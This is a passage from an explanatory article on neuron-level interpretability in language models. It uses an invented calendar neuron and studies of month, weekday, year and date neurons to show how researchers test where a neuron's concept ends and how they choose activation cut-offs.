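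A neuron that responds to time words might also fire just before one appears. For example, it might fire on "of" in "born on the fourth of" because the next word is likely to be a month. The researcher could check this by comparing its activation there with its activation on "of" in "a quarter of", where a month is unlikely to follow. Cammarata reports a similar pattern in a neuron associated with the Titanic. Many of its activations that had seemed unrelated came just before the word "boat". The analysis tool had missed this because it looked only at earlier text.

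### Cutting a passage down and swapping its words

Handmade groups contain only the alternatives that a researcher thinks of. *Neuron to Graph* can find others by automatically trimming passages and replacing words in them. The steps below use the passage "The committee will publish its report in early June", where the neuron's activation is highest at "June".

1. It starts from "June" and adds the preceding words one at a time, working leftwards, until the activation at "June" is at least half of what it was in the full passage. If "June" is enough by itself, the rest of the sentence can go.
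2. It masks each remaining token in turn. The importance of a token is 1 − (activation with the token masked ÷ activation with it in place). A value near 1 means that the neuron needs the token, and a value near 0 means that it doesn't. (The formula printed in the paper has this fraction the other way up, which doesn't fit the accompanying explanation.)
3. It asks DistilBERT for likely replacements for the important tokens that come before the peak, and keeps each new passage that retains more than half of the activation.
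4. It combines the surviving passages into a graph that shows which tokens fire the neuron and which earlier tokens they need.

One such graph shows a neuron that fires on "except" when any of several other words comes before it. Another neuron, in a later layer, depends on "idae", the ending of animal family names such as "Gekkonidae", which can appear at varying distances before the token where the neuron activates most. A researcher who looked only at the token with the highest activation would miss both conditions.

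For the calendar neuron, the most informative test would be to replace "June" itself. The procedure replaces only earlier tokens, so the researcher would have to add this step. The result would depend on how much of the original activation must remain for a word to count as part of the concept. In the invented numbers, replacing "June" with "Easter" lowers the activation from 4.0 to 2.2, just over half, so holidays would count at a threshold of 50%. At 80%, the French months would still count, but weekdays, seasons and holidays would not.

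*Neuron to Graph* tested its graphs on every neuron of a small six-layer model, with ten passages per neuron to build the graph and ten more to test it. It compared them with two cruder rules. One predicts firing whenever a token fired the neuron in the first ten passages, whatever the context. The other also requires the same five preceding tokens. They make good examples of a candidate that is too broad and a candidate that is too narrow:

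| Rule | First layer: precision | Recall | F1 | Last layer: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token alone | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Token and five preceding tokens | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |

(Each figure is an average over neurons, so the F1 scores do not follow directly from the other columns.)

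The graphs strike the best balance, but in the last layer most of their predicted firings are wrong. The paper attributes the decline to neurons in later layers responding to more abstract concepts, which appear in a wider range of words and contexts. The model's activation function was designed to encourage neurons with a single meaning, so neurons in ordinary models may be harder to describe. The test passages came from the neurons' top-20 lists, so weaker activations were not tested.

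A more basic limitation is that a graph contains only exact tokens. One built from "June" and "July" makes no prediction about "October" or the French "octobre" until an example includes it. Someone still has to decide that the tokens represent the concept "months". The procedure also discards every replacement that stops the neuron from activating, although a researcher looking for the concept's boundary would want to keep them.

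In the graphs, the researchers found a neuron that fired on all sorts of unrelated tokens, but only when they were part of a repeated sequence. If a test prompt repeated a list of months, this neuron could easily be mistaken for a month neuron.

### Turning the comparison into a measurement

A researcher who writes every test sentence to the same pattern can't tell whether the result depends on that pattern. In passages from a corpus, the words around the target vary in ways that nobody has recorded. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) generates prompts in which the surrounding words vary at random, at rates measured in a large body of real text, and logs every choice.

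Wilam's targets are pieces of the programming language Python. One is the "for" loop, which repeats an instruction for each item in a list. For each target there are three sets of prompts:

- **Set A** contains the target in its role, for example the word "for" at the start of a loop.
- **Set B** contains the same token outside that role, for example "for" in a comment, in quoted text or as part of a name. Where the token has another grammatical role in Python, some of the prompts use it in that role.
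- **Set C** is ordinary code, generated without regard to any target. It shows how the neuron normally behaves.

Averaging over set A removes the peculiarities of individual prompts. Subtracting the average over set B then removes whatever the token contributes in any role. But neurons differ greatly in how much their activations normally vary, so Wilam rescales each activation x before averaging:

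z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀

profile entry = mean of z over A − mean of z over B

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the neuron's mean and spread on set C at the same kind of position. Wilam uses 20 kinds of position, one for each combination of four token classes and five stretches of the prompt. This controls for the position confound if the targets in A and B fall in the same kinds of position. μ₀ then cancels out, and the entry is the difference between the two averages in units of σ₀.

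Suppose the calendar neuron averages 4.0 on "May" as a month and 0.2 on "May" in other uses, with an ordinary spread of 0.5. Its entry is then (4.0 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 7.6. A neuron with the same averages but an ordinary spread of 10 would get only 0.38, because the difference between its averages is small compared with its ordinary variation.

A profile consists of the entries for all the neurons in the model. To measure its noise, Wilam draws the prompts twice, keeping the same eight basic forms of each target but changing their surroundings. The noise unit is the distance between the two resulting profiles, √(2(1 − cos)), where cos is their cosine similarity. Two targets whose profiles differ by three noise units are three times as far apart as two draws for the same target. Because both draws use the same eight forms, the unit leaves out the effect of choosing different forms, which Wilam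 estimates separately by resampling the forms.

Two null checks test whether the arithmetic could produce a profile when there is no real difference between A and B. One shuffles the A and B labels and recomputes the profile. The other splits a single set in half and treats the halves as A and B. Wilam's rule is to draw no conclusion from the true profile unless it is larger than the 95th percentile of these sham profiles.

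Wilam ran this procedure on OpenCoder-1.5B, a model for writing code with 147,456 neurons, using 188 Python constructs and 720 prompts per set in each draw. The two draws agreed closely, with a median cosine of 0.986, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.17. An untrained copy of the model with random weights reached about 0.71, so high agreement alone is not enough. The null checks needed activations from individual prompts, which Wilam had stored for 31 constructs, and all 31 passed. The true profiles were typically 10.7 times as large as the 95th percentile for shuffled labels and 12.8 times the 95th percentile for split halves, and no ratio was below 6.

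Other checks revealed how much the surroundings matter:

| What changed | Effect on the profiles |
|---|---|
| Fewer prompts | 56 of the 720 were typically enough for a cosine of 0.99 with the full profile |
| A different mix of surroundings | A typical shift of 2.3 noise units, and less than one unit for only 4 of the 188 constructs |
| Longer prompts | More than 5% of neurons were sensitive for 8 of the 31 constructs, and about half for "for" and "with" |
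| Neighbouring constructs made equally common in A and B | A shift of 2.95 noise units for "for" and 5.5 for "with" |

The last row reflects a flaw in the prompts. Wilam had planned to keep A and B within 15 percentage points of each other in how often any neighbouring construct appeared, but for the eight constructs where this mattered, the largest gaps were between 19 and 68 points. Their profiles therefore include some response to neighbouring constructs, which is the neighbouring-word problem again.

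The profiles can also be used to separate a token from its role. Wilam took the 5% of neurons with the largest entries for each construct and compared the sets. "For" in a loop and "for" in a comprehension, a compact way to build a list, shared about a quarter of these neurons. Chance would give 5%, and two draws for the same loop gave 87%. Indented and unindented "for" are different tokens with the same role, and their overlap was about half. So neither the token nor the role fully determined which neurons responded. For 14 of 16 constructs tested, zeroing the selected neurons damaged the model's predictions more than zeroing an equal number of random neurons did.

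### What time words would require

Wilam starts with a concept and looks for neurons, whereas the researcher with the calendar neuron starts with a neuron and looks for its concept. The same measurements can be used for both. Profiles for months, weekdays, seasons and durations would each contain an entry for the neuron, and comparing those entries would show how broad its concept is. The noise unit and the null checks apply to whole profiles, so the researcher would also need to compare the neuron's own entries across the two draws.

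Wilam lists what a natural-language version would need: a fixed list of concepts, a tagger (a program that labels the role of each word), a definition of set B for every word, a reference corpus, suitable kinds of position and a place to take the reading. The tagger is a new source of error. Python's grammar determines whether "for" starts a loop, but an English tagger will sometimes mislabel a word like "spring", which can mean a season, a coil or a source of water.

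The choice of corpus also matters. The different mix of surroundings changed nearly all of the Python profiles by more than the noise, and English varies at least as much between genres such as news reports and novels. A researcher should therefore report the kind of text along with the result. Months also tend to appear near numbers and years, so set B would have to contain just as many numbers and years.

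Set B is the hardest part. Some time words, such as "second", "fall" and "March", have other meanings, and "April" and "June" can also be people's names. The token has to match, so "May" can't be compared with "may". Wilam kept a construct only if at least 80% of its prompts in both sets had the same token at the point of measurement, and 19 of the 188 constructs failed.

"Thursday" almost always names a weekday, even in a book title or quotation marks, whereas "for" in a comment does not start a loop. A neuron that responded perfectly to weekdays would therefore fire on "Thursday" in every use and get an entry near zero. For words like this, set B would have to contain different words in the same slot, such as "on Broadway" in place of "on Thursday". The subtraction would then no longer remove the effect of the token, so the researcher would need other near misses to rule out a response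 to the spelling alone.

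## What have studies found about neurons that respond to time?

Researchers have reported neurons that respond to month names, verb tense, release dates and years. Few of them tested these neurons on related text that falls outside the label, so some of the neurons may respond to something broader or narrower than their labels.

### Months, dates and tense

The narrowest case is neuron #1925 from *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, the month neuron that also responds to "presidential". It belongs to an English-to-French translation model trained on United Nations documents. The model is an LSTM, an older design that processes text word by word and has no MLP blocks. The part that processes the English text has about 2,000 neurons.

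The researchers trained a classifier to predict a word's category from these neurons' activations, then checked which neurons had the largest weights. A couple of neurons held a quarter of the total weight for months, while it took several dozen to hold the same share for nouns. Other neurons may also carry information about months, because they held the remaining three quarters of the weight and the classifier's training penalised the use of many neurons.

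"Presidential" ranks sixth among the neuron's ten words, ahead of April, May, February and December. The neuron may be responding to nearby dates, since UN documents often mention dated presidential statements and elections. The model reads each sentence in both directions, so even a date after "presidential" could affect the activation at that word. A researcher could test this explanation by trying "presidential" without a date, and by pairing a date with a different adjective. If dates are the cause, the neuron should also fire at "parliamentary" in "the parliamentary election in May".

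The three months missing from the list may have ranked a little lower. The study switched neurons off only in large groups, so it doesn't show how much neuron #1925 alone contributes to translation.

*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) gives two automatically written descriptions of one sparse-autoencoder unit. The first is "months or the word 'Bank' followed by a year". According to the second, the unit responds to dates and needs both a month and a day to activate fully. The descriptions imply different responses to "July 2016", which has no day, but the top examples include full dates such as "February 21, 2020", which fit both.

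Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, describe a neuron in an English-to-Arabic model that responds to verb tense. Its activation is positive on present-tense verbs such as "recalls" and negative on past-tense verbs such as "published". It is also negative on "held", which lacks the usual "-ed" ending, so the neuron doesn't rely on spelling alone. But it fires weakly on plural nouns such as "videos" and "punishments", probably because they end in "s" like many present-tense verbs. As a detector of tense, it had an F1 score of 0.56. The plural nouns are useful near misses, although Bau and colleagues found them in ordinary test sentences rather than constructing them as tests.

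Time can also be only one of the things a neuron responds to. Avrahamy and colleagues split the gate vector of neuron 9005, in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, into vocabulary channels. One channel contained words that mark time, and others contained negations and code for graphical interfaces. Sentences written to match each of these descriptions produced significantly higher peak activations than neutral sentences. This is evidence that the neuron responds to all three, but it doesn't show how far the time channel extends, because the neutral sentences don't test words that are close to being time words.

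### Dates that the text does not mention

A name such as "Carl Sagan" or "Bohemian Rhapsody" contains no time word, but a model may have learned when the person died or when the song came out. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for neurons that track such dates. They used three sets of text:

| Set | Number of items | Date to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death, from 1000 BC to AD 2000 |
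| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date, from 1950 to 2020 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date, from 2010 to 2020 |

Their search had four steps:

1. They ran each name or headline through a Llama-2 model and recorded the residual stream at its last token.
2. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in that state, to predict the date.
3. They looked for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe.
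4. They took the dot product of each recorded state with those neurons' weights and compared the results with the true dates.

In Llama-2-7b, the probe explained about 79% of the variation in both death years and release dates, and 56% for headlines. Neuron 3610 in layer 19 had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. That is high for a single neuron, since the probe's 79% corresponds to a correlation of very roughly 0.89, and the probe uses all 4,096 numbers in the state with weights chosen for the task. However, the dot products in step 4 are not activations, because the activation in a gated model such as Llama-2 also depends on a second dot product.

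A correlation with release dates could have other causes. Musical styles change over the decades, so a neuron that responded to hip-hop would also tend to activate more strongly on recent songs. Gurnee and Tegmark report that their time neurons were sensitive to every type of item in the data, which counts against an explanation based on music alone. A more direct test would compare songs of the same style from different decades.

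Researchers tested whether the model uses neuron 3610 by holding the neuron at a range of fixed values while giving the model prompts of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19". This changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book.

They also set the neuron to zero and listed the ten places in a sample of Wikipedia where the model's predictions worsened most. Only two of the ten were dates, such as the "7" in "1958–197". Seven were in the titles of songs, albums or other works, and one was in a person's name. For another time neuron, 9387 in layer 18, none of the ten were dates. For instance, the model did worse at naming the album that included a single from June 1993.

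These results fit a neuron that helps the model recall works from the right period, but they would also fit a neuron for popular music. This ambiguity is partly due to the Wikipedia sample, which consisted of articles about places and contemporary entertainment, so a general time neuron had little chance to affect other subjects. Gurnee and Tegmark didn't report whether either neuron fires on "June", "yesterday" or a year written in digits.

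### Years compared with other numbers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) made a comparison closer to a near miss in *The Other Mind*. They gave ten open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families every value from 1525 to 2524, once after "Year:" and once after "Number:". The digits were the same each time, so a neuron that detected only the digits would respond equally to both prompts.

They called a neuron "temporal-preferential" if it passed three tests:

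- Its average activation was higher after "Year:" by more than two standard deviations.
- The difference was statistically significant after a correction for the number of neurons tested.
- Its activation was higher after "Year:" for more than 95% of the values.

Typically, between 0.67% and 1.71% of neurons passed the selection, mostly in the middle and later layers. The selection leaves out neurons whose negative pole responds to years, because their activation decreases after "Year:", so the true share of neurons that distinguish years from numbers may be higher.

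A more serious problem is that each condition had only one label. A neuron that responded to the word "Year", whatever came after it, would pass all three tests. A neuron that distinguished "Number:" from most other labels might also pass. Testing more labels would help rule out these explanations. If a neuron responds to years, it should respond to prompts such as "Born:" and "Founded:" as it does to "Year:", and to prompts such as "Price:" and "Page:" as it does to "Number:".

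Li and colleagues then averaged the activations of the 1,000 neurons with the strongest preference. In several models, the average was lowest for a year near the present and rose towards both the distant past and the distant future. The pattern was clearer in larger models. To describe it, they fitted a curve to the selected neurons in each layer, separately for past and future years:

average activation = α × log(|2025 − year|) + β.

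On a logarithmic curve, multiplying the distance from 2025 by a given factor always raises the curve by the same amount. Going back from 2015 to 1925 multiplies the distance by ten, and so does going back from 1975 to 1525, so the curve rises equally in both cases. In Qwen2.5-72B, the curve fit best at layer 71, where it explained 76% of the variation for past years.

It is unclear how well the curve describes any one neuron. An average over many neurons can be smooth even if each responds to a different period. The curve may also reflect how often each year appears in text, since 2020 is much more common than 1540 or 2450. Li and colleagues found that separate models trained to represent the meaning of text also placed distant years close together, and they think the structure of the training data contributes to the pattern.

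### The same neurons for months, weekdays and sums

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the seven weekdays lie in order around a circle in the residual stream of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as do the twelve months. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" When they moved the model's state at the word "Monday" to another day's position on the circle, the model's answer shifted towards the answer for that day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire state at that word.

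In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds days and months as ordinary numbers instead of moving that many places around the circle. For "six months after August", it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

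They traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. They had chosen these neurons because a large part of each one's output vector lay in the directions that carry the sum. Setting all 28 to zero had the following effects:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with the 28 neurons at zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 14% |
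| Hours | 93% | 51% | 4% |
| Ordinary addition | 95% | 24% | 0.5% |

Setting all the other neurons in layer 18 to zero instead lowered accuracy only to 78% on months and 86% on ordinary addition.

Feucht and colleagues found that the neurons' activations also follow numerical patterns, as the last row shows. The neurons are therefore not calendar neurons, or even neurons for time in general, as the first three rows alone might suggest. Neuron 8409's concept has more to do with the last digit of a number than with time. Its pattern repeats every ten units, even though months repeat every twelve and hours every 24. It responds in much the same way to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seven months after June" because both are 6 + 7.

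This is the strongest test of a boundary among the studies of individual neurons here, because it includes a task that resembles the others but doesn't involve time. It covers only one model and only questions that involve counting forwards. The set of 28 neurons may also be incomplete, since most of the new errors in ordinary addition came from sums of large numbers.

### Weekdays and clock time

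Engels and colleagues also suggested that the weekday circle represents time continuously. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" moved the state at "Monday" slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it slightly towards Tuesday. If so, Monday evening would lie between Monday and Tuesday on the circle.

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in Llama-3.1-8B. They used sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]", with 22 clock times and all seven days, and recorded the residual stream at the weekday. They analyzed the recordings with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction mostly tracked the hour, and the next two formed a plane that mostly tracked the day.

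Information about clock time and information about the weekday were almost completely separate. When the researchers compared the average states for different hours, 99.8% of the variation lay outside the weekday plane. The main direction for clock time was at 88° to the plane, nearly a right angle. They also found the small shifts towards neighbouring days that Engels and colleagues had seen, but these were at most 6.3°, compared with 44–60° between one day and the next. Phrases that had nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy", produced similarly small shifts.

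Gupta and colleagues then checked whether the small shifts affect the model's output. They used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the state at "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). A change of the same size along the direction that separates "early" from "late", which lies off the circle, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore has information about the time of day at the weekday token, but does not appear to use the circle for it.

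These measurements concern the residual stream, to which many neurons and attention heads contribute. They don't identify a weekday neuron, but they do suggest what one might look like. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around the circle and a neuron's input vector points exactly at Tuesday. If its dot product with Tuesday's position is 1, the values for the other days follow from the angles between them:

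| Day | Dot product |
|---|---|
| Tuesday | 1.00 |
| Monday and Wednesday | 0.62 |
| Sunday and Thursday | −0.22 |
| Friday and Saturday | −0.90 |

This neuron would hardly respond to the hour, but "days of the week" would be a poor description of it because it distinguishes between the days. A neuron for days of the week in general would have to respond to something all seven days share, and their positions on the circle differ.

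In excerpts from web pages, the states for a single weekday were spread over about 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only about 0.90 times the radius apart. Most of this spread came from the preceding text, which moved all seven days together. A neuron that takes its input from the plane could therefore have the same activation for Tuesday in one passage and Wednesday in another. Researchers could control for this by changing only the weekday in each passage, as Gupta and colleagues did. When they subtracted the average of each passage's seven versions, the spread fell to 0.23.

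### Which studies tested a boundary

Huang and colleagues checked written descriptions such as "days of the week" and "four-digit years" against inputs that should and should not fire the neuron. The other studies vary in how close they came to such a test:

| Finding | Closest thing to a near miss | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Month neuron #1925 | None | "Presidential" without a date |
| Tense neuron | Plural nouns that happened to occur in the text | A planned set of words ending in "s" or "ed" |
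| Release-date neuron 3610 | None | Works of similar style from different decades |
| Neurons that prefer years | The same digits after "Number:" | Other labels, and other time words |
| 28 addition neurons | Ordinary sums | Other models, and counting backwards |
| Weekday plane | Phrases such as "very rainy" | Individual neurons |

The evidence for neuron #1925 is only an association between the neuron and a list of words. The inputs to neuron 3610 are also only correlated with dates, although experiments that changed the neuron's value show that it affects the model's predictions. Li and colleagues tested one boundary, between years and numbers, but the logarithmic curve is a correlation. Two studies, one by Feucht and colleagues and one by Gupta and colleagues, compared time with something else and then changed the model's internal values to see whether the output changed accordingly.

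These findings suggest that these models don't represent "time" as a single concept. Llama-3.1-8B represents the day and the hour in nearly separate directions, and it adds months with neurons that also add ordinary numbers. A single neuron could still respond to all time words. If its input vector points partly along two unrelated directions, it can respond to both, for example by firing on "Tuesday" and on "six o'clock". Showing that a neuron is this broad would require testing it on months, weekdays, years and clock times separately, and none of these studies did that for a neuron they described as responding to time.

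## Where does the concept end when the response fades gradually?

A neuron's activation is a matter of degree, and the network does not set a threshold above which the neuron counts as firing, so a researcher who wants a sharp boundary has to choose one. The choice matters most for a neuron like the invented calendar neuron, whose response weakens step by step from months to weekdays, seasons and holidays.

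### Three cut-offs for one neuron

Suppose a group of words belongs to the concept if its average activation exceeds a cut-off. With a cut-off of 3.0, the calendar neuron's concept is months and weekdays. Lowering the cut-off to 2.0 adds seasons and holidays, and the concept becomes "named parts of the calendar". Lowering it to 0.25 adds durations, clock times and "march" in the sense of a walk. That set is close to "time words", except that it includes this sense of "march" and leaves out "later".

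Individual sentences vary around these averages. If the activations in every group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the share of sentences above each cut-off is as follows:

| Group | Average | Above 3.0 | Above 2.0 | Above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 4.0 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Weekdays | 3.1 | 58% | 99% | 100% |
| Seasons | 2.6 | 21% | 88% | 100% |
| Holidays | 2.2 | 5% | 66% | 100% |
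| Durations | 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Clock times | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Other capitalised names ("Paris") | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 38% |

With a cut-off of 3.0, weekdays count as part of the concept even though 42% of the weekday sentences fall below it. With a cut-off of 0.25, more than a third of the sentences about places like Paris pass. A cut-off of 1.3, midway between holidays and durations, puts less than 4% of any group on the wrong side, because the neuron rarely produces values in a wide range around 1.3 for these groups.

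### Setting the cut-off by a rule

Researchers who study thousands of neurons can't inspect each one for a gap, so they need a general rule. The simplest is to count any activation above zero as a response, but this works poorly for gated neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations were positive at about half of all tokens, according to *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026). Even the gate's output alone, before the second multiplication, was positive at about a quarter of tokens.

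Three other rules set the cut-off further from zero, and each depends on the text in its own way:

- **A percentile.** The researcher counts, say, the top 1% of tokens. If 3% of the tokens in a set of news reports are calendar words, the top 1% will be mostly months and weekdays. If only 0.5% of the tokens in a set of novels are calendar words, at least half of the top 1% must be something else.
- **A share of the maximum.** If the calendar neuron's highest activation in a corpus is 6.0, a threshold of 50% gives a cut-off of 3.0. One odd passage that reaches 8.0 would raise the cut-off to 4.0 and exclude half of the month sentences.
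- **A multiple of the ordinary spread.** With an ordinary average near zero and a spread of 0.5, four spreads give a cut-off of 2.0. But calendar words contribute to the spread. If they make up 3% of tokens and average 3.0, they produce a spread of about 0.5 by themselves. At 0.5% of tokens they produce only about 0.2, and four spreads come to roughly 0.85.

In the last example, the cut-off changes a lot but the concept stays the same, because no group's average lies between 0.4 and 2.2. Trying several cut-offs is an easy check. If the list of groups stays the same over a wide range, the boundary probably depends more on the neuron than on the rule.

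A high cut-off discards real activations, but most weak ones seem to matter little. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of neurons on each token in one Qwen model, its prediction error rose by 2.9%. However, inneratom-ai (2026) found in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the share of neurons a model needs varies with its size.

### Giving each concept its own range

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, replace the single cut-off with a separate range for each concept. Their method, NeuronLens, collects a neuron's activations on examples of a concept and computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ. The concept's range is

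[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ],

which covers about 99% of a bell curve. To erase the concept, the method sets the neuron to zero only when its activation falls inside that range. The "neurons" here are numbers in the residual stream, not hidden units of an MLP block.

The researchers tested BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B on tasks such as sorting news stories into four topics, short messages into six emotions and encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. For each category, they chose the neurons with the largest average activations, 30% of the layer in Llama and 50% in GPT-2 and BERT. They then compared erasing the range with masking the whole neuron, which means setting it to zero on every input. Ideally, the model would stop recognising the target category and still recognise the others. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points:

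| Model and task | Target, whole neuron | Target, range only | Other categories, whole neuron | Other categories, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

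Erasing only the range removed the target almost as completely as masking the whole neuron and did less damage elsewhere. It also harmed Llama's general text prediction less, raising perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.0 to about 8.0, compared with between 11.6 and 12.8 for whole-neuron masking. In BERT, neither method lowered accuracy on the other categories.

The Llama results are still poor in absolute terms. Erasing a single category's ranges cut accuracy on the other encyclopedia categories from 100% to about 34%. Accuracy started at 100% because the researchers kept only examples that the model had classified correctly. Many activations inside the erased ranges must have been helping the model recognise other categories.

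Narrower concepts gave cleaner results. When Haider and colleagues erased the pronoun "they" from Llama, masking whole neurons lowered the score by 50 points on "they" and 40 on the other pronouns, while masking only ranges of their activations lowered it by 61 and 9. This task resembles separating months from weekdays more than sorting whole news stories does.

The width of the range is also a choice. On GPT-2's news task, widening it from 0.3 to 2.4 standard deviations lowered accuracy on the target topic from 90% to 61%. Widening it to 4.5 lowered that accuracy by less than two more points, but reduced accuracy on the other topics from 93% to 88%. So 2.5 is a reasonable setting for that task, but the method still requires a threshold.

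### Can an activation identify the concept?

One objection is that the ranges overlap. If months and weekdays can both produce an activation of 3.5, we can't tell from that value which one the model has read.

Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between concepts as limited, particularly in the neurons most active for a concept, but they often measured a large overlap. In Llama, the activation distributions for two emotions overlapped by more than 75% in 42% of comparisons, and by less than 25% in only 4%. For news topics, the overlap exceeded 75% in 28% of comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't fully separate the concepts in a neuron. Two bell curves can overlap almost completely, so their finding that nearly all the distributions were close to bell-shaped doesn't show that the concepts are separate.

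Further evidence comes from example texts. For one Llama neuron, texts near the middle of the science and technology range were about microchips, while those near the top mixed technology with business. However, the language model that identified these themes was given the category labels and which part of the range each text came from, so the pattern it found may partly reflect that information.

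With a standard deviation of 0.5, the calendar neuron's range for months runs from 2.75 to 5.25. About 76% of weekday sentences and 38% of season sentences also fall in that range, so erasing "months" would erase most weekdays too.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, deal with overlap by calculating how likely each concept is at a given activation. If all the concepts are equally common, the probability of concept c at activation x is

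P(c | x) = p(x | c) / Σ p(x | each concept),

where p(x | c) is the height of c's activation curve at x. For four of the calendar neuron's groups, this gives:

| Activation | Months | Weekdays | Seasons | Holidays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 4.0 | 82% | 16% | 2% | 0% |
| 3.0 | 6% | 46% | 34% | 13% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 6% | 32% | 62% |

An activation of 5.0 is enough to identify the concept with near certainty, but 3.0 is not. The probabilities also depend on how common the concepts are. If weekdays were three times as common as each of the other groups, the probability that an activation of 3.0 came from a weekday would rise from 46% to 72%.

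Fereidouni and colleagues erase a concept by multiplying each activation within 2.5 standard deviations of the concept's mean activation by 1 − P(c | x), where P(c | x) is the probability that activation x belongs to concept c. The more likely an activation is to belong to the concept, the closer it moves to zero. In Gemma-2-2B, this raised perplexity by 0.1 to 0.6 across five datasets, compared with 0.7 to 2.3 for masking a range of activations and 11 to 24 for masking the whole neuron.

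The same experiments weaken the case for ranges. The researchers measured selectivity by subtracting the accuracy lost on other concepts from the accuracy lost on the target concept. Ranges were clearly more selective than whole-neuron masking on only one of the five datasets, the one on parts of speech. On the other four, the two methods were within 1.5 percentage points of each other. In this model, ranges therefore protected text quality much more than they protected neighbouring concepts. The probability method was more selective than ranges on three datasets and less selective on two.

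### Measuring the overlap

Fereidouni and colleagues also score how well a neuron separates several concepts. Their score uses entropy, H, which measures how spread out a distribution is. For k concepts,

JSD = H(average of the k distributions) − average of their k entropies

D = √(JSD / log₂ k).

The first quantity is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, D. It is 0 if the neuron responds identically to every concept, because averaging the distributions then changes nothing, and 1 if the distributions don't overlap.

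In Gemma-2-2B, the "neurons" had average scores between 0.31 and 0.41 on the five datasets. These "neurons" are again numbers in the residual stream, so the results don't show how MLP neurons would score. Features from a sparse autoencoder scored 0.43 to 0.65 with a dictionary of about 16,000 features and 0.45 to 0.71 with about 65,000. Their advantage was smallest for emotions. Part of the advantage may come from the scoring rule, which gives a perfect 1 to any unit that is active for only one concept. A sparse feature can meet that condition far more easily because it is zero on most inputs, while a residual-stream number is almost never zero.

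Separability correlated with how selectively the researchers could erase a concept, at 0.77 for methods that suppress only some activations and 0.66 for masking whole neurons. But the calculation pooled sparse autoencoders with ordinary neurons, so the general difference between the two could account for much of the correlation.

The study of language neurons uses a simpler measure, the overlap coefficient, which is the area that two activation curves share. Here are both measures for pairs of groups in the calendar neuron:

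| Pair | Difference in averages | Overlap | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays and seasons | 0.5 | 62% | 0.40 |
| Months and weekdays | 0.9 | 37% | 0.65 |
| Months and holidays | 1.8 | 7% | 0.93 |
| Holidays and durations | 1.8 | 7% | 0.93 |

The neuron's response drops as much from months to holidays as it does from holidays to durations. A researcher who tested only those three groups would find two equally good places for a boundary. They would also need to test weekdays and seasons, whose responses fall between those for months and holidays, to see that the first drop is gradual.

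*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* turns this idea into a rule. For each neuron, it divides seven languages into two sets so that the largest overlap in activations between a language in one set and a language in the other is as small as possible. The neuron counts as a language neuron if that overlap is below a threshold, which was set so that 1% of neurons would pass and was about 40% in Llama-3.1-8B. The rule would divide the eleven groups in the calendar experiment into months, weekdays, seasons and holidays on one side and everything else on the other, with no cut-off on the activation itself.

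Replacing the overlap coefficient with the Jensen–Shannon measure barely changed which neurons counted as single-language. Of the neurons selected using at least one of these two measures, 95% were selected using both. Measures that also reward a large distance between the curves agreed much less, at 47% and 58%, because they favoured neurons whose activations vary widely.

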